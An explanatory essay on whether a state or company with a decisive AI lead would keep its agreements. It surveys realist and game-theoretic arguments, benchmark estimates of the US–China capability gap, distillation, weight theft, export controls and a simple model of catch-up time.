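# How long an AI lead would last, and whether expecting to lose it makes a leader keep its agreements

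## What is a decisive AI lead, and what has its length to do with agreements?

An AI lead is the advantage held by the state or company with the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some writers on AI policy expect that a large enough lead would let its holder dominate every other country. If so, the holder could presumably break any promise it had made while it was weaker. But that depends a good deal on how long the lead would last, because a leader that expects to be overtaken must also expect to deal with a stronger rival that it once cheated.

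Suppose that two powers, A and B, sign a treaty dividing the solar system's resources equally. The prize is large, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. When they sign, A and B are about equally strong, and each expects the other to respond to a land-grab with its own land-grab or something worse. Ten years later, A's AI systems have pulled far ahead. A can build rockets, robots and weapons that B cannot match, and it could take everything before B launched a second ship. Does A keep the treaty?

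A realist answers no. Realism, in the study of international relations, is the school that explains what states do by their power and interests, and gives little weight to law or professed values. Realists argue that, because no authority above states enforces treaties, A kept to this one only because of what B could do in return. Since B can no longer do anything, they conclude that nothing holds A to the treaty.

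The premise about authority is old, and few people dispute it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that cooperation could not develop without a central power to police it, and Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from the observation that nations today deal with each other without one. States cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to anyone else, so they "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises", as Oye (1985) writes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, where "anarchy" means the absence of a world government, not disorder. Oye adds that governments often bind themselves to mutually useful courses of action anyway. The question is why they manage it in some cases and fail in others.

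AI could undermine the premise about retaliation. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might reassure its adversaries if it gained overwhelmingly powerful AI. They observe that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires that a wronged state can impose consequences later. A state with dominant AI might escape those consequences, or stop caring how other states treat it. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by breaking a promise, since a state that destroys its reputation must then rule as a tyrant over people it could simply have outgrown. But they think this would probably not be enough on its own to make the state keep its promises.

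But for the realist claim to hold, B must be unable to retaliate later as well as now. If A's advantage lasts five years, A can take the asteroids in the first year but will face an angry equal in the sixth. The realist claim therefore includes an assumption about how long A's advantage will last, which its usual short statement leaves out.

### Being ahead, dominating, and staying dominant

The standard term for an advantage like A's is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's **decisive strategic advantage**. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough to allow its holder "complete world domination". The **leader** is the actor with the most capable AI, and the **follower** is its nearest rival.

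Either of them may be a company, since companies currently build the most capable systems. That complicates talk of treaties, which companies do not sign. The complication may matter less than it seems, because a government can buy what its companies make, and foreign governments may assume that a company has close ties to its government whether or not it does. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go.

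People who fear or hope for a decisive advantage often treat three different conditions as one: being ahead, being able to dominate, and being able to stay dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a "dominance doctrine" in which each condition leads to the next. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead grows at an accelerating rate. The leader uses its better AI to build better weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, effective missile defences, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. It then uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI programme, which creates a world order that nobody can challenge. Bostrom calls this end state a *singleton*, a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

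Any link in this chain can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The link from being ahead to being able to dominate is currently disputed, mainly over nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed with his co-author Nikita Lalwani by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones. A state with much worse AI would still be dangerous to attack if it had a few hundred missiles that would survive a first strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* presents an opposing scenario in which, by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research cuts the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford the huge build-up needed for a disarming strike, and the follower could not build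 countermeasures in time. This is a forecast about costs a decade away, and several parts of it would have to come true together. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether any AI system could confer a decisive advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level.

A decisive advantage is also hard to gain because domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, as the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. What it requires depends on the circumstances, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Likewise, an advantage that is decisive against B now may not be decisive against B in ten years.

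Definitions of a decisive advantage differ on whether it must last. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify a duration. Patell and Guest adopt a stricter one, which also requires the holder to be able to sustain its position indefinitely. Under their definition, a temporary decisive advantage is a contradiction in terms, yet a page later they suggest, reasonably, that adversaries might expect an American one to be temporary. Bostrom's definition is better for asking how long such an advantage would last, because it leaves that question open.

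A leader able to dominate for a while might try to make its position permanent, as the space treaty example shows. Forethought imagines a country that produces 90 percent of the world's output thanks to better technology. Normally its lead would fade, because it would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it takes the resources of the solar system while it is still ahead, it turns a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in resources. Breaking the treaty might therefore keep the others from ever becoming strong enough to hold A to account. Forethought is unsure how far this goes, mainly because **diffusion**, the spread of the leader's knowledge or technology to others by any route, could keep a country from ever reaching 90 percent. It also leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could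 take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space.

### Measuring a lead

People commonly describe AI leads in time, saying for example that a rival is "five months behind". That phrase can cover very different situations, so it helps to separate three quantities.

The **capability gap** is the difference in what the two sides' AI systems can do at a given moment. The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader first had the capabilities the follower has now. The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today.

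The table below uses invented numbers for a test of AI systems with no maximum score. The follower scores 150 in every row, and only the speeds and the leader's score change.

| Leader's score and speed | Follower's speed | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160, gaining 2 points a month | 1 point a month | 10 points | 5 months | 10 months |
| 160, gaining 2 points a month | 5 points a month | 10 points | 5 months | 2 months |
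| 200, gaining 10 points a month | 1 point a month | 50 points | 5 months | 50 months |

The calendar lag is five months in every row. A follower that has found a way to copy the leader's work (the middle row) would need only two months to catch up. When the leader accelerates and the follower does not (the bottom row), the gap is five times as large and catching up would take more than four years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, is describing the bottom row's situation when he argues that a lead of only months could be decisive. If AI progress becomes very fast, months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

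Before breaking a treaty, A would want to know how long it could cheat without being punished, and none of the three numbers quite measures that. Catch-up time comes closest, but it assumes that the leader stops, and a leader would probably keep going. If A keeps gaining points faster than B, B never draws level. But B can punish A without drawing level. It needs only enough strength to make A regret what it did, and when nuclear weapons are involved, that may be a good deal less than parity. The period in which A can cheat unpunished could therefore end well before the lead does.

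### Agreements that nobody enforces

The usual explanation for why A and B would have kept the treaty in the first place is that it was a **self-enforcing agreement**, which each party keeps out of its own interest, with no court, police force or other higher authority to compel it. The economist Lester Telser set out a theory of such agreements in the *Journal of Business* in 1980, and Oye applies the idea to states.

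A side's interest in keeping an agreement usually lies in the future. Each side would gain by cheating today if only today counted, but both would do badly if both cheated from then on. If they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, each must weigh the gain from cheating once against the cooperation it would lose afterwards. The **shadow of the future** is how much these expected later dealings affect a choice made now. Axelrod, a political scientist, tested the idea by inviting people to submit computer programs that played a repeated game of this sort against one another. The simplest program won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament, in which 62 entrants tried to beat it.

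In a shorter version of the book's argument, Axelrod says cooperation depends on "the durability of the relationship" and has little to do with trust. His best-known example is the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill, against their commanders' orders. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so a unit that broke the understanding could expect its victims to shoot back. Axelrod also argues that arms control can be stable only if each side discovers violations before they have piled up so far that retaliation no longer deters. If A's ships could claim half the asteroid belt before B spotted them with its telescopes, the treaty would be at risk even while the two were equals.

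The shadow of the future shrinks when one side seems likely to fail. Axelrod takes an example from commerce: once a manufacturer begins to go under, even its best customers stop paying their bills and claim that the goods are defective, because they do not expect to need that supplier again. A manufacturer is in a much better position if everybody expects it to be back in business next year and to remember who paid. In the space case, B is the manufacturer and A is the customer, so the example favours the realist only if A expects B not to recover.

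Axelrod's theory does not settle this, because one of its conditions is that no player can eliminate the other or leave the game, so each can cooperate or cheat in every round. A permanent decisive advantage violates that condition, while a temporary one suspends it for a few rounds. Whether A should still cooperate during those rounds depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the punishment A would face once the advantage ends. Game theorists have made this comparison exact.

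Some states also keep a treaty because they have no wish to do what it forbids. Oye calls this harmony and advises considering it before concluding that a state resisted temptation. If A turned out to have no use for asteroids, its compliance would not be evidence about the effect of the shadow of the future.

### Would the lead be lost, and does the leader think so?

The argument now depends on whether A would in fact lose its lead and whether, when deciding whether to break the treaty, A believes that it would.

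Whether a leader chooses to keep an agreement depends on how long it believes its lead will last, not on how long the lead will actually last, though the two would match for a well-informed leader. A review of Axelrod's book in the magazine *Reason* states his conditions for cooperation in terms of what people think. They must believe that they will face similar decisions again and that what they do now will affect what they get then, and they must care enough about what they get then. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, similarly conclude that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive" in whether states cooperate.

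Suppose A's government wrongly believes its lead will last forever. It breaks the treaty and takes the solar system, and six years later B catches up and punishes it. The treaty is broken even though the lead was temporary, as the optimists said. Now suppose A's government wrongly expects B to catch up soon. It may keep the treaty for decades when it could have broken it without being punished. Evidence about how long leads last therefore affects agreements mainly through what governments conclude from it, and a government in the middle of a race may misread it.

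B's beliefs also matter. Patell and Guest stress that an adversary might be tempted to attack first if it believes the United States will soon gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is technically possible. An adversary that expects the advantage to be temporary needs less reassurance, because American restraint would have to last only until the advantage ended.

Believing that the lead will end also does not determine what A does. If A's government is sure that B will be its equal again in six years, it might honour the treaty to be on decent terms with B by then. It might also decide to use those six years to take the solar system so that B never catches up.

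## How far behind the leader are its rivals now?

Most writers on AI leads treat the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Estimates published in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. These are all calendar lags. Nobody can measure catch-up time directly, because no leader has stopped to let a rival catch up.

### Seven months, or four

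Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model then available and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by at least four. The largest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. American developers made every model that led the index during this period.

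That analysis ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. At least one has done so since. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in a later table from Epoch AI. The best American models scored about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025. By Epoch's method, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. A lag measured this way grows daily until the follower releases a better model.

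Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the **model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Many studies therefore compare open models with closed ones and treat the gap as a rough guide to how far China is behind.

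Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They then applied a lenient rule, counting an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these re-estimates. If they had required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

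The gap averaged eight points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of seven to eleven. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress. The same data therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on what "behind" means.

Analysts can't avoid some discretion in measuring the lag, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a follower's score almost never matches an older leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing the follower with the leader's next higher-scoring model understates the lag, while comparing it with the next lower-scoring one overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both sides' scores and compare those.

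### One model, several lags

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap just as much. In mid-June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index of demanding tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, and Opus 4.7 was then two months old.

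Z.ai's claim is less exaggerated than it may look. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7 on one coding test that runs every model through the same software. A model can be two months behind at coding but six months behind overall.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. The model performed at about the level of GPT-5 on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today.

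Cyber abilities matter separately here because a disabling cyberattack is one way a leader might prevent retaliation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

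The cyber gap has probably not continued to narrow. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on Epoch's own cyber index and a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The British and American institutes also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, including on how far it could get in exploiting 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

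### Why the numbers disagree

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark. The gap had been 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28 percent lower than the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

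China did not fall from 3 percent behind to 28 percent behind in a few weeks. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4, but when the best models get most of a test right, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. This problem is called benchmark saturation. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile changed its set of tests. On the old set, with data up to 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model. The new set is evidently harder, since the top score fell from 60 or more to 53 although the leading model was newer, and harder tests spread models' scores further apart. Some of the later 18-point gap may also be a real widening, but the tests and the models changed together, so we can't tell from the index how much.

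Training models for specific benchmarks is another source of disagreement. According to *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail, and the practice is an industry standard. The comparison would still be fair if every company did this equally. But open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which nobody can train for, so Edwards and Emberson suspect that open-weight developers do it more.

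*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which matches CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But private tests have their own bias. People who run them on Chinese models often rent the models from outside hosting companies, whose poor set-up can lower the scores.

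Public tests also leave out models the leader has not released. Edwards and Emberson note that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The published lag therefore measures how far rivals are behind the leader's released models, but a government deciding whether to break a treaty would also care about the unreleased models its laboratories have.

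Finally, months are a poor measure of a lag when the speed of progress changes. Epoch's figure of 14 points a year is for models that reason at length before answering. Other models have gained about six points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equals about eight points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one.

The same lag can also matter more in practice at one time than at another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work when it caused alarm in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic has built its revenue. This matters because a follower can retaliate without catching up to the leader.

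### One company against another

The gaps between companies are much smaller. On the scores in Epoch AI's table, first place changed hands four times in under four months, passing from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. Some of these changes mean very little. In December, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 of a point, when the uncertainty in each score was several points. Anthropic missed first place in February by 0.6 of a point. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, reached a score that the leaders had passed two months earlier.

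A company that broke a promise because it was ahead could expect several competitors to match its current products within a few months, perhaps within weeks. The American lead over China does not depend on any one of these companies, so the United States would keep that lead even if OpenAI permanently lost first place.

### Chips

China's disadvantage appears to be larger in **compute**, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is useful for AI only if there are chips to use it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory, where it is far behind.

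The table lists Epoch's estimates of the computation used to train individual models, in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

| Model | Developer, country | Release | Index score | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | 126.0 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 (speculative) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 (speculative) |
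| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 144.9 | 15 (speculative) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier, so by training compute Moonshot is years behind. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, which probably took eleven times as much compute to train, and beat Grok 4, which may have taken 86 times as much.

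Compute may still matter. A follower can copy methods that the leader found by expensive trial and error, so it may need far less compute to reach a known level than to go beyond it. Qian reports that compute shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. She thinks progress at the frontier increasingly comes from post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from its initial mass of data. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training accounted for about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55 percent by late 2026.

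Chips also limit what a country can do with a model it already has. Tom's Hardware reports that the recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips. In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla assumed that somebody else hosts the model. Among models that fit on a single server, the best open one was ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Even with a newly released model, a government that wanted thousands of AI agents working on weapons or research would still need the hardware to run them all.

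Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, expects unequal strength of this kind, and in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 he argued for an asymmetric two-power outcome. Model test scores give some support to the idea that there are two leading powers. In May 2025, the best new model from Mistral, the leading French developer, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, when the American frontier stood at 147 and DeepSeek had passed 139 four months earlier. Compute is better evidence that the two powers are unequal. But neither the test scores nor the estimates of training compute can establish that the asymmetry will last.

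### Is the lead durable?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises the idea that a country should give up safety regulation to win the AI race. The sacrifice makes sense only if winning brings a durable lead, and Abiri objects that leads in AI disappear quickly. His evidence is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

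If that trend had continued, the gap would have vanished during 2025, but Stanford University's AI Index still put it at 2.7 percent in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). If the figures are comparable, the gap stopped closing soon after Abiri's series ended. The lags in months are also poor evidence of steady convergence, since most of those measured in 2026 are within the range Epoch found for 2023 to 2025.

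Abiri's criticism still holds in a narrower form. The United States has kept first place since 2023, so its lead has been durable in one sense, but it has not kept any particular ability to itself for long. Chinese developers have typically matched each level of general performance within about a year, and usually sooner. Country A in the space treaty could take the asteroids unpunished only if it kept its abilities to itself, because B could punish it from second place.

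Observers still disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Lea wrote in October that China's progress casts doubt on whether American supremacy will last. Ahmed reported in November that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on **distillation**, the training of one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Mozilla's estimates suggest instead that open models are catching up with closed ones. The length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year if both rates held, which is a good reason to be cautious about the estimated rates.

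American policymakers may pay little attention to these figures. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before it considers slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations, but people still describe China as catching up or even winning, often because they mistake its ambitions and resources for achievements. A government that believes China is catching up will expect a much shorter lead than the tests suggest.

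## How do rivals catch up, and can the leader stop them?

A follower can gain on the leader by doing its own research or by learning what the leader already knows. The second way, called diffusion, ranges from reading the leader's announcements to stealing its model weights. Country A in the space treaty could block some of these routes. If A can easily stop B from copying, it can expect to stay ahead for longer and has less reason to fear what B will do later.

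### Announcements and people

The cheapest way for rivals to catch up is to watch what the leader shows in public. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a graph showing that its scores rose as it did more computing per question. Forethought thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Presumably rivals learned from the graph that the approach worked, which is expensive to find out for oneself. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which it built by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

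A leader could close this route by announcing nothing, but a company that never shows what its products can do will struggle to sell them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that secrecy also conflicts with the openness that public debate and accountability require.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory, and by the following April its Muse Spark model was about two months behind the leaders. Outsiders can't tell how much the recruits contributed to that. A government could forbid researchers to join foreign rivals, but a ban would probably drive away some of the foreign talent that its own laboratories depend on.

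### Distillation through paid access

A follower can distill the leader's models without spying, because the leader sells access to them. It can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers.

The best-documented cases of distillation come from the companies that complain of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, who spread the requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. In some prompts, the labs asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave them examples of reasoning to train on. In others, they had Claude grade answers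 so that they could use the grades to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could make. A single account therefore looks like ordinary use, and a provider has to find the pattern across thousands of accounts.

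In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They added that the well-known $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

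It is much harder to say how far distillation explains Chinese progress. SCSP warns that the counts are providers' allegations that nobody has independently verified, and that benchmarks cannot separate gains due to distillation from those due to a follower's own work. The providers also compete with the companies they accuse. And "the core" is a strong phrase for DeepSeek, at least on Anthropic's figures, which attribute only about 150,000 exchanges to it, roughly 1 percent of the total for the three laboratories. Those figures cover only the traffic that one provider caught, however, and a count of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability has passed from one model to another, because well-chosen exchanges may teach a model a lot.

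Anthropic has responded to distillation by building detection systems, checking identities more strictly and sharing intelligence with other companies. The US agencies went further and suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web observes that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers with no way to know. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

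Even strict checks would not stop all distillation. Followers also buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the leading models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A provider cannot detect that by watching for suspicious accounts. To stop distillation altogether, the leader would have to stop selling its best models and lose the revenue that helps pay for the next ones.

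### Espionage and stolen weights

Hackers can steal technology that the leader does not sell. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking operation in which the company saw signs of Russian state espionage. The hackers stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. They recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. The victim was a drone technology maker, not an AI laboratory, but the case shows how much one theft can reveal. The hackers also used Claude throughout their operations, so a leading AI company's own product helped them steal the technology.

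The worst thing an AI laboratory could lose is its model weights, since whoever copies them has the model. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 should stop even those states' top-priority operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. They think a company could not reach level 4 or 5 through a quick fix over a few months. Besides being expensive, military-style security would probably slow researchers down.

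Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that no company or state is likely to get very far ahead, because a competent rival can always catch up by stealing. They also argue that a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a leader at level 30 might dominate a follower at level 15, but it is much less obvious that it could dominate one at level 29. If it could not, the follower would not need to steal every new model, because an occasional theft would keep it close enough.

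Their argument relies on what present security would allow, not on a known theft of a leading model. It also needs two qualifications. First, stealing the weights lets B draw level, but B then starts to fall behind again unless it can improve the model itself or steal again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum touch on this when they add that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the model. Second, B still needs enough chips to run what it steals.

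They also expect a rival that cannot catch up to consider setting the leader back by sabotaging its data centres or attacking them with missiles. A leader that made its weights impossible to steal might therefore face a more dangerous response than theft.

### The follower's own research, and the chips it needs

Secrecy can't stop B from doing its own research. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains alongside the distillation. Some copying now also goes the other way. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

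Short of sabotage, a leader can slow a rival's research mainly by denying it compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese developer can get round these controls by buying smuggled chips or renting computing time from a data centre abroad. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The Biden administration wrote rules to keep China from getting AI computing through the cloud, but Trump rescinded them a few days before they were due to take effect. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a bill that would extend export controls to cloud access. Cloud companies would lose customers under such a law, and somebody would have to check who is really renting.

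The evidence on whether export controls lengthen the American lead is indirect. DeepSeek came close to the leading models in early 2025 with much less computing. Liu (2026) recalls in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that this started a debate about whether the controls had failed. Anthropic replies that people misread such results, because the Chinese advances depend in significant part on abilities taken from American models, and distilling at that scale itself requires advanced chips. If Anthropic is right, the controls would slow both B's research and its copying.

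That explanation is convenient for a company that has long supported the controls, but it may be right. If it is, a laboratory short of chips can use distillation to get within a few months of the leader, and the controls preserve a lead of only a few months for as long as distillation continues.

The controls were in force throughout the years for which Epoch measured China's lag, so its measurements don't show how far behind China would have been without them. The best evidence that the controls work is probably Qian's report that compute shortages hold Chinese researchers back.

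The usual objection to export controls is that they spur substitution. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and Forethought expects China to benefit from the innovations of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, as it builds its own supply chain. The country's developers also have a strong reason to get more out of each chip they have, and DeepSeek is the standard example. But building a chip industry takes years, so controls could still lengthen a lead now, then shorten it later. A leader that expected the next few years to be decisive might accept that trade-off, but one that expected a long contest should not.

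### Why catching up slows down

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models how rivals catch up and gives a rough idea of how much closing some of these routes would help the leader.

Let G be the capability gap at the moment when the leader halts. The follower gains *a* points a month from its own research. Diffusion closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month, on the assumption that a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. At first, then, the gap shrinks at a monthly rate of

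a + dG

The first term stays the same, but the second gets smaller as the gap closes. To find out when the gap reaches zero, note that a + dG is the same as d × (G + a/d). So the quantity G + a/d shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, as a radioactive substance does, and after t months the remaining gap G(t) satisfies

G(t) + a/d = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt)

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Putting zero on the left and rearranging gives the catch-up time T:

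T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG/a

Here u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment of the halt.

The calendar lag is easier to find. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, both were moving at a + dG points a month, so the lag was G/(a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a ratio that depends only on u:

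T / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If a follower copies nothing, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The ratio rises as the follower relies more on copying, and it reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the time of the halt. A six-month lag then takes twelve months to close.

The table works this case through for a gap of 100 points.

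| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower covers 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six. It slows down because there is less left to copy, and by the end it moves at about a fifth of its original speed.

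A leader that slows down without stopping is safer still. As long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, here 3.4 points a month, the follower never overtakes it. But if the leader halved its speed, its lead would shrink towards 37 points, and a follower that far behind could catch up with a halted leader in about seven months instead of twelve.

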